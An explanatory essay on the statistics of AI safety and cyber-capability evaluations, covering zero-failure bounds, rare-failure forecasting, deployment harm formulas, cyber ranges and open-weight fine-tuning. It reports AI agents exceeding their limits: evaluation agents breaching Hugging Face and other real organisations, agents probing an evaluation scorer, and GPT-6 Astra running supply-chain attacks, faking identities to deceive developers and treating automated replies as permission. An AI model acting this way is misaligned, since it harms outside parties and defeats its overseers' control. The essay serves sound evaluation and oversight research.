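In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An investigation by METR, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. On 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during its own cybersecurity tests. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic noticed the breaches only when it reviewed old runs after the OpenAI incident.

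Anthropic described its evaluations as misconfigured. On this reading, the evaluators were at fault for giving the models internet access. A model that treats everything it can reach as part of the test may do things it would not do for a customer. The breaches would then be much stronger evidence about how well the company isolates its tests than about how the models behave in real use.

The same breaches can also be evidence about the models. An open connection explains how the models could reach a real organisation, but not why they went ahead. The strength of this evidence depends on what the evaluators had told each model about its targets, whether anything indicated that a system was real, and whether the model continued after noticing this. A model that ignored clear signs that a system was real would be a concern in any setting where it has similar access.

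Harmful behaviour in a test is a concern even if the model sincerely believed the test was only an exercise, because a model can also mistake real use for a test. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of ordinary conversations as tests. If a model takes fewer precautions when it believes that nothing is real, it could mistake a customer's systems for a test and be less careful with them. Evaluation awareness would then make the model behave worse in tests than in normal use, but the test results would still indicate a real danger.

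Whether the behaviour carries over also depends on the agents' aim. METR judged that OpenAI's agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, which resembles the metagaming that Williams and colleagues measured. Agents in ordinary use may have a similar aim even without an evaluation scorer, because they also face automatic tests and reviewers. An agent that broke into other systems to satisfy those checks would be dangerous there too.

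Mowshowitz treats Anthropic's breaches mainly as evidence about monitoring. Anthropic's argument for low risk depends partly on the company noticing if its models behave badly. By his account, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times before anyone found out. Dividing the three breaches by that number would not give a breach rate for real use, because many of those runs may have given the model no reason to interact with an outside system.

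Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the rating rose from very low in February to low in the Risk Report of 14 August. Mowshowitz attributes the change to increased uncertainty. The Risk Report covers events only up to 15 July, so the change is not clearly a response to the breaches that Anthropic disclosed two weeks later.

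Repeating the tests in a properly isolated copy of the test environment could help separate the two readings. Evaluators could state the permitted targets in some runs and leave them vague in others, and include systems that appear to belong to someone else. If the model stays within clear limits, the original instructions probably contributed to the breaches. If it crosses them anyway, correcting the network settings would protect outsiders during the next test but would not change the model's behaviour.

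## What a test without failures shows about rare harms

Suppose that in the invented 520-prompt test, every reply was harmless, the grader made no mistakes, and the model responds to real users as it did to the evaluator. The model could still fail once in every thousand uses, because a model with that failure rate has a 59% chance of completing 520 prompts without a failure. In a product that handles a billion requests, that rate would produce a million failures.

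### The highest failure rate a clean test allows

If a model fails in a share p of uses and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians treat a failure rate as ruled out if it would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p gives the highest rate that the test does not rule out:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

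The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in a 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) that surgeons use it when they read that an operation has had no complications, provided that n is above 30.

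For 520 prompts without a failure, the bound is about 0.57%, or one in 174. The result is compatible with up to about 57 failures in 10,000 uses, or 5.7 million in a billion. An evaluator would need about three million trials without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million. Even then, a billion uses could include up to 1,000 failures. A single failure among the three million trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 in a million.

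The 5.7 million is an upper limit, not a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a 2002 paper in *The American Statistician*, argues that using such limits out of caution can backfire when people base later decisions on them. For example, if two models never fail a test, the one tested on 100 prompts has an upper limit of about 3%, so it looks about five times as dangerous as the one tested on 520.

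The paper recommends starting from what is already known, such as how often similar models fail, and considering the full range of uncertainty when making the decision. Without such knowledge, the estimate depends on an arbitrary starting assumption. With 520 prompts and no failures, two standard choices, a uniform prior and a Jeffreys prior, give average estimated failure rates of about 0.19% and 0.10%.

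### How much a clean result should change a belief

The bound shows which failure rates are still possible, but not how much a clean result should reassure someone worried about a particular rate. Bandana Kaur addresses this in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a July 2026 preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a company laboratory. Kaur does not claim that the mathematics is new, and recalculating the main formulas and sample sizes confirms them.

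The calculation compares two hypotheses. Under one, the model's harm rate is elevated (p₁), and under the other it is acceptable (p₀). The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the chance of that result under the first hypothesis divided by its chance under the second:

Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]^n

The new odds that the rate is elevated are the old odds times Λ. A Λ of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a Λ near 0 is strong evidence for the acceptable rate. Kaur usually sets the acceptable rate at half the elevated one. If the elevated rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, the chances of no failures in 520 prompts are 59.4% and 77.1% respectively, so Λ is 0.77. Someone who started with even odds should then put the chance that the model has the elevated rate at 44%.

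| Rates compared | Chance of a clean test at the higher rate | Chance at the lower rate | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the higher rate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 59.4% | 77.1% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 94.9% | 97.4% | 0.97 | 49% |

Passing all 520 prompts is strong evidence against the 1% harm rate in the top row. A model with that rate should fail about five times, and it would pass every prompt only about once in 186 attempts. At a 0.1% harm rate, the expected number of failures is only about 0.5, so a test without failures would not be surprising.

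Kaur compares each rate with half that rate, which affects the numbers, but the result in the middle row would be weak even if the alternative to 0.1% were a model that never fails. The ratio would then be 0.59, and belief in the 0.1% rate would fall only to 37%.

In the preprint, Kaur correctly calculates that when the rate at issue is 1%, a clean test carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a test with one failure. This comparison is easy to misread. A 1% harm rate predicts about five failures, so both results favour the lower rate. When the rate at issue is 0.1%, a single failure does count against the model, with a ratio of 1.54.

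Kaur's "evidential ceiling" is the largest factor by which one result can change the odds, given a fixed testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds that the rate is elevated if the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. The table shows how many clean prompts it takes to change the odds by different amounts.

| Harm rate at issue | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
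|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

A regulator would need a hundredfold cut in the odds that a model is unsafe if the regulator started from even odds and considered an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough to meet this standard for a failure rate of 1% but not 0.1%. Comparing two models takes more prompts. An evaluator needs about 3,700 for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that one fails 1% of the time and the other 0.5%.

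A more discriminating test can provide the same evidence as a larger test set with far fewer trials, and Kaur does not conclude that evaluators should keep building larger test sets. Suppose a red-teaming campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. Achieving the same reduction with clean prompts would take about 4,400 of them when the rate at issue is 0.1%. A campaign that also breaks 90% of unsafe models but breaks 85% of acceptable ones would reduce the odds by only a third.

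The 90% and 10% are invented, and real values are hard to obtain. To measure the first, a developer needs a model it knows to be unsafe. The second is even harder to measure because it requires models known to be acceptable. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the attacker sends a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the model's earlier answers.

### When the calculation breaks down

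All these figures assume independent trials. Test sets often contain many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by a "design effect":

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 1.1%. If all 10 versions in a family always gave the same result, the test would amount to 52 independent trials and the bound would be 5.6%. Kaur cautions that using the reduced number in the formula gives only an approximation, and recommends statistical models that represent the correlation directly.

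Counting replies instead of prompts can create the same problem. For Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts and reported four prompts with a reply judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates from these counts a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. Users receive individual replies, but Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful.

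The calculation also fails, for a different reason, when users search for failures. The bound applies to requests drawn at random from the same source as the test, but attackers keep trying until something works and then share it. If a model's failure rate were 0.57%, the upper bound, someone who tried 520 new requests from that source would have a 95% chance of causing at least one failure. Attackers can also use requests that the test's source would never produce, and the clean result provides no bound for those.

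Even harmless-looking changes in a request's wording can make a harmful reply much more likely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make the new versions more effective. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful reply to a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance with the most effective rewording.

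Angell and colleagues also sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests. The share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply rose from 0.3% with a single sample to 17.9% with 10,000 for Olmo-3-7B, and from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. Some of this increase may come from mistakes by the AI judge. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, then 63% of requests will show at least one "harmful" reply in 10,000 tries even if the model never fails. The researchers acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, but they do not correct their headline percentages for them.

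A grader that misses failures makes the bound too low. If it catches a share s of harmful replies, the evaluator has to divide the bound by s. For 520 prompts, this correction raises the bound from 0.57% to about 1.15% if the grader catches half of all failures, and to 5.7% if it catches a tenth, which is conceivable for subtle deception.

The definition of failure also affects the estimate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the number of requests by the failure rate to get the expected number of failures under each of three definitions. The strictest counts only harmful replies, the next adds every other reply that isn't a refusal, and the broadest adds gibberish. A broader definition makes failures more common and so easier to measure, but an evaluator interested in serious harm then has to work out how often the milder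 events lead to it.

### Forecasting failures that no test has seen

A test without failures is more informative if the evaluator records how close each prompt came to causing one. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, measure this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) with the elicitation probability, the chance that a given prompt produces the behaviour in question. A prompt that got a harmless reply may still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a harmful one. Evaluators can estimate this chance by sampling many replies, or by computing the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful text.

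Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probabilities often grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. They convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They then plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher, fit a straight line, and extend it to rarer prompts. A straight line means −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In this invented example, that factor is two-thirds. The evaluator measures the first two rows and forecasts the rest.

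| Number of prompts | −ln p | Expected elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

A test of 1,000 prompts with one reply each would almost certainly find no failures here. But the forecast suggests that a million prompts would include one that causes a failure about once in 15 tries.

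To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of just the highest ones, was too low 72% of the time.

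The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If most were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by much more. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so these misses were small in absolute terms, but a small probability matters when people send a billion requests.

Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test with whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, forecasts of when the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often system prompts (the instructions a developer gives a model) would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers. They used multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect what a model does when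 it can act freely.

The forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many prompts as the evaluation, and both sets came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not test changes in how people use the model or attackers who adapt to it. They expect the method to extend to billions of requests, but checking this directly would have been too expensive.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later tested the method on real user prompts that WildChat marks as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which is a reason for caution. Schwarzer and Niekum show that random noise usually pushes such forecasts upwards, so the underestimates probably reflect the shape of the models' risk scores.

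An evaluation may find no failures because it lacks a rare kind of prompt that appears in real use. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a trigger that occurs once in a hundred million prompts. A test of a million prompts would probably miss it, while ten billion real requests would include it about a hundred times. If common prompts provide no information about how the model responds to the trigger, no method that uses only common prompts can forecast the failure.

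One proposal is to train the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In tests in two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a password-guarding game and about 14 in a grid with rare traps. A developer using the method would still need to include the right kinds of rare input in training, which is hard for failures that nobody has thought of.

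Other researchers have reduced the number of samples needed to measure rare failures. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, sample from the altered version, and weight each reply by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. This method could replace the fixed sentences that Jones and colleagues mostly relied on, but it requires access to the model's weights.

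Angell and colleagues also accurately predicted the worst case among new prompts from their estimates. However, they split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, so the "new" prompts were apparently rewordings of requests already in the evaluation. Predicting the worst case for new kinds of requests would be harder.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare events using only a model's replies. Its method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If 10% of prompts produce a long reply, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those produce an extremely long one, then the probability of an extremely long reply is 0.1%. At each step, the method searches for prompts similar to those that came closest to the rare event. With as few as 200 queries, it estimated how often models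 including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long replies.

Eshra and colleagues prompted models with strings that a program built from another model's vocabulary, rather than requests from users. They therefore offer the probabilities as a common measure for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use. They also tested only for excessive length and repetition, which are much easier to score than dangerous advice.

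### What monitoring after release adds

Real use provides far more trials than any test, and they involve the actual product and its users. A million independent conversations without a failure would put an upper bound of three in a million on the failure rate. Monitoring can also reveal kinds of failure that nobody tested for and changes in use that make old test results outdated.

Before examining conversations with GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted that they would find no new kind of misaligned behaviour at a rate of about 0.003% or more. Their audit found none. By the rule of three, it takes about 100,000 conversations without a failure to support that bound, and at that rate a billion conversations could still include 30,000 failures. The evidence that their audits can detect new behaviour is limited to one fairly common case, calculator hacking, which they found by looking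 back at an earlier model.

If a month of monitoring finds no misbehaviour, that does not guarantee the same for the rest of the year. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. OpenAI changed system prompts and other settings during these periods, so users were not the only source of the variation. A developer still has to keep monitoring even if the model stays the same.

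Jones and colleagues suggest applying their forecasts to live traffic. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability so far and estimate how much longer the model can stay in use before a failure becomes likely. The forecast would improve as data came in and depend less on old test prompts. It could give the developer a warning before the first failure, but only if the dangerous prompts resemble those already seen.

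Ordinary monitoring detects failures after they happen, and it often misses the first one. Suppose a developer checks a random 1% of conversations with a grader that catches 80% of failures. Each failure then has a 0.8% chance of being detected, so on average 125 failures occur by the time the developer finds one. That delay may be acceptable for calculator hacking, because the developer can correct the model and the users have lost little. But if a model gives someone the missing step for a biological weapon, the first failure may be enough to cause the harm, and the developer cannot take the information back.

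Checking every conversation shortens the delay but doesn't remove it, unless the check blocks the reply before the user sees it. Such a check is a safeguard, and the developer needs to know before release how often it misses a failure. Measuring that directly for the rarest failures would again require more trials than anyone can run. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once would be about 10%.

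## The same result in different deployment settings

A model's test results stay the same when a developer gives more people access to it, but the expected harm can change enormously. A simple formula shows what else the harm depends on:

added harm = N × a × u × Δ × L

Here N is the number of users in a year, a is the share of them who attempt a particular harm, and u is the share of attempts that the safeguards fail to block. Δ is how much the model raises an attempt's chance of success compared with existing tools, and L is the average loss from one success. Multiplying the first four terms gives the expected number of added successes, because blocked attackers fall back on existing tools and add none.

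Suppose an evaluation finds that a model raises an attacker's chance of success by two percentage points. Suppose also that one user in a million attempts an attack, and does so only once. The developer could give the model to 500 testers and block nothing. It could run the model on its own computers as a service for 100 million people and block 95% of attempted attacks. Or it could publish the weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that anyone can download, run and alter it.

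| Setting | Users | Expected attackers | Attempts not blocked | Expected added successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers without blocking | 500 | 0.0005 | 100% | 0.00001 |
| Hosted service | 100 million | 100 | 5% | 0.1 |
| Open weights | 100 million | 100 | 100% | 2 |

With the same result of 0.02, the open release adds 20 times as many expected successes as the hosted service and 200,000 times as many as the test programme. Whether each deployment is acceptable depends on the loss per success. If each success is a fraud that costs $10 million, the expected losses are $100 for the test programme, $1 million for the hosted service and $20 million for the open release. If each is an attack that costs $1 trillion, the expected losses are $10 million, $100 billion and $2 trillion, and even the test programme would need a good justification.

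The evaluation measured only Δ, and only for the people and tasks it included. A separate safeguard evaluation might provide the 95% figure. The developer can forecast the number of users, but the share of attackers and the loss per success are assumptions that can't be checked by testing the model. If there are really ten attackers per million users, every figure in the last column is ten times too low.

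The terms can also affect one another. Someone who wants an unblocked model has a reason to steal a tester's account. If there is a 1% chance of such a theft in a year, the test programme's expected added successes rise from 0.00001 to about 0.0002, nearly all of them from theft. On the hosted service, the safeguards block 95% of attempts, but if each attacker can make ten independent attempts, 40% of attackers get through at least once, and the expected added successes rise from 0.1 to about 0.8.

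Uplift trials often report a ratio, so converting their results into Δ also requires an assumption about how many attackers would succeed without the model. A risk ratio of 1.4 is an increase of 0.02 if 5% of attackers would succeed without it, but 0.2 if 50% would.

### What a cyber range measures

In cybersecurity, evaluators often measure whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish by itself. They test this on a cyber range, which is a simulated network. The success rate on a range is not Δ, because it doesn't show what attackers could do without the model. An expert may be able to break into an easy network without help, while a beginner may have no chance.

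AISI built a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts.

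| Model | Range | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

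With ten attempts each, the difference between 3 and 6 could be luck. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a range with industrial equipment, which no model had done before. This makes it more likely that the improvement is real.

The Last Ones starts after the attacker has gained access to the network. It has no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model is not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The range also doesn't measure any part of the harm formula that depends on people, such as how many attackers would use the model and whether they could gain initial access.

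Zero Energy removed some of these limitations. AISI designed it as a hardened network with automated protection on individual machines and did not intentionally plant a route to compromise. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a GPT-6.2 Astra run had a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. At that price, 100 runs would cost an attacker about $17,000. The share of users who attempt harm then matters less than the number of attacks each of them can afford.

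The range still had no security team to respond to an intrusion, and AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration error also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The models only had to recover an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. However, better elicitation could improve the models' results.

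Twelve successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy are compatible with a true success rate there as low as 78%. Because every run attacked the same network, the result doesn't show what share of other networks the model could break into. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, shows how much the target matters. On tasks that use current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol therefore solved some of these challenges despite failing every run on Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra failed more than a third of them.

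Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports his view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. That view draws on what the NCSC knows from other work about how well British companies protect themselves, which the range did not test.

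### From selected partners to general release

Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026, according to the reply by Amodei that Mowshowitz reprinted. At first it offered them only to a limited set of partners for cyberdefence. It made them generally available in June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards.

The models had become more capable in the meantime. The newer version of Mythos Preview did better on AISI's ranges, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) says that Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, improved modestly on cyber benchmarks. Someone who looked only at capability results would have expected access to become more restricted. In terms of the formula, Anthropic increased N and relied on better safeguards to reduce u. It had also given defenders time to fix flaws, which can reduce Δ because an attacker with the model has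 fewer flaws to exploit.

There is some evidence that defenders used the time. CyberScoop reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company that began testing Mythos in April, published 26 entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, covering 75 issues in its own products. It typically publishes fewer than five entries a month. The company also used Claude Opus 4.7 and a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.5, so the results can't be credited to Mythos alone. The count doesn't show how many attacks the fixes prevented, since attackers might never have found some of the flaws.

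Amodei estimates that the delay probably used up a significant part of Anthropic's lead of several months. Keeping Mythos from attackers prevents less harm if they can get similar help from another model. Epoch AI notes that sceptics point to GPT-5.5, which is on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. GPT-5.5 also matched the 3 out of 10 that the earlier version of Mythos Preview scored on The Last Ones.

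OpenAI also staged the release of GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical for cybersecurity under its risk policy. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a plan to make the model widely available while limiting its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and later to defenders through OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive work.

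OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the models refused real attackers at these rates and nothing else blocked the attacks, u would fall from 41% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra, almost a factor of five. Expected harm from misuse would still rise if Astra's Δ were more than five times Sol's. These refusal rates don't measure u, because OpenAI chose the test prompts, other safeguards also block attacks, and real attackers can try again.

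OpenAI responded to the Zero Energy result by pointing out that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. This response is less reassuring about approved users with fewer restrictions, or about an attacker who steals those users' access.

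### When the model attacks without being asked

The harm formula assumes that a malicious user starts the attack. But a model can also cause harm by taking unauthorised actions while working for an honest user, which OpenAI lists as a separate risk. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra for such actions before the model's public release, using a simulated environment and switching off the cyber classifiers, the filters that detect and block hacking activity.

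Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI then explicitly told Astra that it could attack only certain local systems, but it still occasionally completed attacks on simulated targets on the internet.

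The 29.2% figure isn't an estimate of how often the public version would attack someone, because OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block such behaviour and few users give a model a hacking task in which attacking outsiders would help. But the tests don't measure how well those safeguards work. If the safeguards stopped 95% of these attacks, about 1.5% of Astra's runs in the same situation would still end in an attack, compared with 0.3% of Sol's.

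The result is more directly relevant to trusted testers, because they may use the model for advanced hacking tasks with fewer restrictions. Checking who they are reduces the chance of deliberate misuse but does little to stop attacks the user never wanted. Suppose each of the 500 testers in the invented example gives the model 100 difficult hacking tasks a year, and one task in 10,000 leads to an unauthorised attack that nothing blocks. That would be five attacks a year, whereas deliberate misuse by the testers was expected to add only 0.00001 successes.

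Such a programme therefore needs protection against the model as well as its users. AISI suggests that sandboxing (isolating the model from other systems) and monitoring may be necessary, though both could become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI says it monitors Astra's reasoning and actions in production and automatically stops activity that may be unauthorised. A developer could keep such a monitor running even for testers permitted to do advanced cyber work.

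Human supervision may also matter. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor might have said no, so the result is more worrying for an agent that works unattended than for one whose user answers its questions.

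In OpenAI's own test, the two models ranked in the opposite order. OpenAI gave them the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack and checked whether they would try to compromise the surrounding security systems. Without production safeguards, Sol tried in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

Both results can be correct, because the two tests presented different temptations. OpenAI developed its test after the Hugging Face incident and also trained Astra to respect security restrictions. That training may have carried over better to OpenAI's test than to AISI's. Astra is also better at hacking than Sol, so it may complete attacks that Sol would not. But AISI found that Astra also engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often, so greater skill is probably not the whole explanation. Neither ranking is enough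 to decide which model is safer to leave unattended in a new setting.

AISI says the main limitation of its results is that Astra may have recognised the simulation. Real incidents make the results harder to dismiss for this reason. During an earlier AISI test with live internet access, agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and AISI later investigated why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack. OpenAI says AISI had not told the agents exactly how they could use the internet, which may have contributed. The incident involved other models, so it supports the concern about Astra but doesn't show how often Astra would act this way.

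### Testing open weights after harmful fine-tuning

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer block requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. Users can also fine-tune the model (train it further), which can remove its refusals and teach it new skills, so u and Δ may both be higher than they were in tests of the released version. An evaluator therefore needs to test what the model can do after someone has modified it for harmful use.

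Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to estimate its worst-case risks. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. For biology, they gave the model a web browser and used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train it on tasks related to creating threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model exploits a weakness to find a hidden piece of text.

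The modified model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which in both areas was itself below the level that OpenAI's policy calls High. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might add slightly to biological capabilities but did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most biology evaluations, at least one existing open model scored the same as or close to the larger gpt-oss model.

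The comparison with o3 is about how dangerous the modified model could be, and the comparison with other open models is about how much danger its release would add. Wallace and colleagues say that both comparisons contributed to the decision to release the model. A score for the unmodified model would have been much weaker evidence, because the people of most concern would not have to use that version.

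OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss with its own training technology, which it describes as leading the field, so most attackers in 2025 would probably have done worse. But the weights remain available, and attackers can fine-tune them later with better training methods, tools and data. A test that was close to a worst case when OpenAI ran it may therefore not remain one. The result is also stated only for "most" evaluations, so gpt-oss may have been ahead on some, and an attacker can use whichever model is best for each part of a plan.

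Developers can try to keep a model from learning dangerous skills by removing certain material from its training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. A low score on a filtered model would therefore be reassuring about someone who downloads the model and only runs it, but less so about someone who can retrain it.

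Government evaluators have also measured how far open models lag behind closed ones. In AISI's cyber tests in 2026, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a full-length run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI had not tuned the open models for these tests, so it thinks the results may slightly underestimate their abilities. The results are not worst-case estimates like those Wallace and colleagues attempted.

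The size of the gap affects how long safeguards on a hosted model can keep its capabilities from attackers. Haigh used an estimate of 4 to 6 months to predict that open models would probably match Astra's cyber capabilities during 2027. AISI warned that its measurements did not show whether open models would repeat the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so the prediction could be wrong. If it is right, the safeguards on Astra will have delayed wide access to such capabilities by months, which is useful mainly if defenders use that time well.

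### Compared with what?

The Δ in the harm formula is an estimate of marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people could already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* for judging open models by their marginal risk. If a web search or an older model already gives an attacker the same help, withholding a new model deprives honest users of it without making anyone much safer.

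Under their framework, an analyst identifies a specific threat and assesses what risk and defences already exist without open models. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how hard it would be to defend against any increase, and states the remaining uncertainty and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to research on misuse such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found too little evidence to estimate the marginal risk compared with earlier technology. They also found that some disagreements arose because researchers had studied different parts of the problem with different assumptions.

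*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) notes that open models can be compared with older technology or with closed models. Closed models are a difficult baseline because their safeguards prevent some harmful uses. An open model might score the same as a closed one tested with its safeguards off. If those safeguards would block 95% of attacks, the open model still adds risk because it can help the attackers whom the closed one would have stopped. A fair comparison uses what attackers can get from the closed model with its safeguards on.

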